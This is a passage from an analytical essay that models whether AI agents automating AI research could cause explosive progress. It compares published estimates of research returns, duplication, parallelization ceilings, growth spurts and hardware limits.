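| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
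| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | AI software, people and chips combined | about 1 | none given |

Most central estimates are a little above 1, but only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models lies entirely above 1. All the estimates come from years when research effort was mostly human and grew at most a few-fold a year.

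Chan and colleagues calculate that if λ/β stayed at Ho and Whitfill's levels and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the central values as λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. At those values, the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 0.76 times as long as the one before. The pace reaches ten times its starting level after eight or nine doublings, when the lab has several hundred times as many agents as it started with, so the forecast assumes that λ stays at 1.4 over that whole range.

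The timing depends on λ as well as on the ratio. If λ is 0.4 instead of 1.4 and the ratio stays at 1.39, β is 0.29 and the pace grows as A^0.11 instead of A^0.39. If the first doubling again takes 4.5 months, the pace rises tenfold after about 54 months instead of 17. Software would also have to become almost a billion times as efficient by then, compared with 370 times for λ = 1.4. A billionfold improvement may well be physically impossible, so a ratio of 1.39 can mean an explosion or a modest speed-up, depending on λ.

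The exponent also matters before the loop starts. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer could use its current computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. Leading companies employ thousands, so this would be roughly a thousandfold increase. That would immediately speed up progress 16-fold at λ = 0.4, but only double it at λ = 0.1. At λ = 1.4 it would speed up progress almost 16,000-fold, which is hard to believe when a single training run can take three months or more. The 1.5-year calculation starts from today's pace, so it omits this jump.

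### When the exponent falls during the loop

If λ changes with the number of agents, progress speeds up as long as the local exponent is above β and starts to slow when it drops below β. For β = 0.3, the table compares the pace of progress under a constant exponent with the pace when the exponent starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.1 with every tenfold increase in agents.

| Agents, relative to the start | Pace, constant exponent of 0.5 | Pace, falling exponent |
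|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 6.3 | 1.0 |

After the first tenfold increase in agents, the two paces differ by about 12 per cent. After the fourth, the lab with the falling exponent is back to its starting pace, even though it has 10,000 times as many agents and far better software.

A falling exponent doesn't always end the acceleration, because the exponent may settle above β. Ord gives an example in which each of A researchers contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A, perhaps because researchers learn a little from one another. The rate of progress is then proportional to A log A, and the exponent on A falls towards 1 but never reaches it. Growth keeps accelerating and outpaces any exponential, but it doesn't reach infinity on a finite date. Ord thinks this kind of growth occurs only under a narrow range of conditions,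 because a little duplicated work or a few harder problems would prevent it.

Whether the equations reach infinity at a finite date depends only on how the exponent behaves at unlimited numbers of agents, which no experiment can test. Li and colleagues prove that they never do if the pace of progress levels off at any ceiling, however steeply it rose before. They note that Chan and colleagues also expect λ/β to fall below 1 eventually, because of physical limits. It is more useful for a lab or a government to know how the exponent behaves over the next few tenfold increases in agents.

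### Trammell's ceiling on useful effort

Trammell puts the limit in a different place. In the min(N, N_max) rule introduced earlier, agents beyond a ceiling add nothing, but better parallelization technology raises the ceiling over time. Whether an explosion happens then depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the ceiling never matters and the standard forecast survives.
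- If it falls behind research inputs but still outpaces the technological frontier, there is an explosion, but it takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once, without any continuing acceleration.

A toy model shows where the boundaries might lie. Let the number of agents grow in proportion to A, as before, and let the ceiling grow as A^p. If p is 1 or more, the agents never outrun the ceiling. If p is below 1, useful effort eventually grows only as A^p, and the pace of progress as A^(λp−β). An explosion therefore requires

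λ × min(1, p) > β

With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the ratio λ/β is 1.67, well above the threshold for explosive growth in the standard model. In the toy model, explosive growth also requires p to exceed 0.6. The table assumes that the ceiling binds from the start and that the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months.

| p | Pace after a 1,000-fold improvement in software | Time until the pace is tenfold |
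|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 4.0 times the start | 31 months |
| 0.8 | 2.0 times | 60 months |
| 0.6 | unchanged | never |
| 0.4 | half | never |

At p = 0.8 the loop still accelerates without limit on paper, but software would have to improve ten-billion-fold before the pace rose tenfold.

Whenever the ceiling binds, the local exponent on agents is zero, even at p = 0.8. A lab that found 100,000 agents did no better on a problem than 10,000 could not conclude from this that no explosion was possible. It would need to repeat the test with better coordination tools, as Trammell proposes, to see how quickly the ceiling moves.

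The model also makes historical estimates of λ/β above 1 weaker evidence for an explosion than estimates below 1 are against one. Trammell points out that if software has improved more slowly than research effort has grown, there is no explosion on fixed inputs, with or without a ceiling. If software has improved faster, the standard model predicts an explosion, but the ceiling may still prevent it.

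Nobody has measured p. Cursor's early agents stalled at about 20 because of a shared lock. A new hierarchy then kept several hundred busy, so redesigning one system raised the company's ceiling more than tenfold. That suggests the first gains come easily. But raising the ceiling is itself a research problem, as Trammell notes, and agents working on it face the same limits as agents working on anything else. A bad design can also be replaced with a good one only once, while in the toy model the ceiling has to keep rising for as long as the software improves.

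Progress at a lab that starts well below its ceiling could accelerate before slowing. Suppose the ceiling begins at ten times the number of agents, with p = 0.4. The number of agents reaches the ceiling when software has improved 46-fold. By then the pace has roughly doubled, and it declines afterward.

### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid assuming a constant λ. They work with local exponents and ask whether the loop would sustain itself now. Acceleration continues without more people or chips if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

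- the return to research, which is λ/β when the exponents are constant;
- the rise in research effort from a given rise in AI capability;
- the rise in capability from a given rise in software efficiency.

They set the return to research at 1 and measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are one point apart on this index. The third number is about 6.5 on the same scale, so the loop sustains itself only if one more point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

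The best available estimate of the actual gain in productivity is about 9 per cent a point. Anthropic released its first coding agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had found no clear gain in engineers' productivity. By 2026, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain works out to 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling over 16 points would be only about 4 per cent a point. To reach the threshold, researchers would have had to become more than nine times as productive over the same 16 points.

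The gain per point may be rising even if it averages 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to increase, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. They therefore don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

A falling λ would work in the opposite direction by raising the required gain. If duplication halved the return to research from 1 to 0.5, each point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 31 per cent instead of 15. Even three times today's estimated gain per point would be too small.

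Spending data offer another way to estimate the gain. If a lab buys the best mix of inputs, the share of its research budget spent on running agents equals the exponent on agents in its total research effort, before any loss from duplication. Multiplying this share, which no lab publishes, by γ, which converts capability into an equivalent number of copies, gives the gain per point. Cunningham and colleagues put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, based on older studies. At 0.3, a lab would have to spend just over half its research budget on running agents to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 even the whole budget would not be enough.

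### Growth spurts

A lab that crosses the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model development much more than others, which would cause growth spurts, or temporary periods of acceleration.

One cause of a falling exponent is a part of the work that AI doesn't speed up. Suppose a training run spends half its computing power on each of two processes, and agents make one of them 100 times as efficient. The run then needs 50.5 per cent of its former computing power, so overall efficiency has not quite doubled. Further work on the improved process adds almost nothing until somebody improves the other one. The other cause is a natural limit. If a piece of low-level code already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast.

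Spurts of progress are most likely where a program can easily check the result, as in making models faster to run, and less likely in work such as designing new architectures. Progress could therefore speed up on tasks that are easy to verify, such as mathematics and coding, while the wider economy changes little.

A falling exponent on agents would also produce a spurt, as in the table where the pace peaked at 1.6 times its starting level. Early on, the spurt would look like the start of an explosion. Li and colleagues give a formula for how many improvements an observer must see to tell reliably, from the shortening gaps between them, that growth is accelerating rather than steady. If each improvement doubles efficiency and the observer accepts a 5 per cent chance of error, the formula gives about 8 doublings when λ − β is 0.39 and about 18, a 260,000-fold improvement, when it is 0.11.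 A spurt might well end before a lab had enough data to show statistically that growth had accelerated.

### Forecasts that keep λ constant

Tadepalli separates two ways in which software can contribute to the loop. Efficiency lets the lab run more agents, and capability lets agents do a larger share of research tasks. In this model, an explosion requires the returns on both to exceed 1. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. When Tadepalli draws the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceed 1 in 49 per cent of draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges only reflect how far published estimates disagree.

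Both returns are proportional to λ, which the model holds constant. If λ fell by 7 per cent as the number of agents grew, for example from 0.5 to 0.465, the central estimate for efficiency would drop below 1. The central estimate for capability would stay above 1 until λ had fallen by about 70 per cent. If λ halved, the efficiency condition would hold in about 8 per cent of draws instead of 56 per cent, assuming the draws are roughly log-normal. The 49 per cent therefore depends heavily on whether λ is the same for a large population of agents as for the human staff on whom the estimates are based.

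Tadepalli concludes that better data on efficiency would resolve 45 per cent of the uncertainty about an explosion, more than all the other inputs together. That calculation ranks only the inputs that vary in the model, which do not include a possible fall in λ. Better measurements of past efficiency would not reveal such a fall.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* also holds the exponents constant, but treats improvements as random events. Li and colleagues take Chan and colleagues' central values as an illustration and assume that each improvement doubles efficiency. The model then takes 19 months on average to reach its infinite date, with a 5 per cent chance of taking less than 10 months and a 5 per cent chance of taking more than 32. This spread comes entirely from the randomness of improvements, since the calculation treats λ and β as known exactly.

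Uncertainty about the exponents greatly widens the range of possible waiting times. If λ − β could be arbitrarily close to zero, the expected waiting time is infinite, even for a forecaster who is certain that λ − β is positive, because values just above zero imply extremely long waits. The forecaster can still give a median date or a probability for each decade, but can't give a meaningful average date.

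Progress also depends on how long each round of improvement takes, which Ord calls the generation time. Each AI system has to be built before it can help build the next one. Unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, efficiency cannot reach infinity on a finite date, however large the gain in each round. The delay is a form of serial work, since more agents cannot finish a training run before the chips do. Growth can still be faster than exponential with a fixed generation time, so very fast progress remains possible. Labs may also shorten the rounds by improving a finished model repeatedly instead of training a new one. Chan and colleagues describe this option but don't say how far it can go.

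### What does not depend on the exponent

More capable agents could speed up research even if extra copies added nothing. Trammell expects that AI could develop research taste, the ability to choose promising questions, much more quickly than people do. Many forecasts leave this out because they convert capability into an equivalent number of copies before applying λ, so a falling exponent reduces the value of intelligence as well as numbers. Tadepalli points out that this conversion implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is implausible, a lab whose agents are getting more capable can keep accelerating after extra copies stop helping. Tadepalli's own model breaks research into tasks but still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within each task, so it leaves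 out the possibility of explosive progress driven by superhuman taste.

Faster agents also avoid much of the limit. *The Novelty Bottleneck* adds that progress driven by speed could be fast in calendar time but slow in the AI's own time. Human overseers would then have little time to react, even though the agents went through every step in order.

Growth through more hardware runs on a separate loop. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could in principle sustain an acceleration without discovering better algorithms, and the condition for this does not include λ. Hardware also doesn't suffer from duplicated work, because a second identical chip factory is as useful as the first. The computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

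Electricity, capital and public opposition limit hardware growth. Local protests led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Building also takes years, whereas a lab can deploy better software almost immediately. If the exponent on agents falls quickly, AI progress would therefore depend more on how fast companies can build chips and power stations, and would look more like the past decade than like the forecasts of explosive growth.
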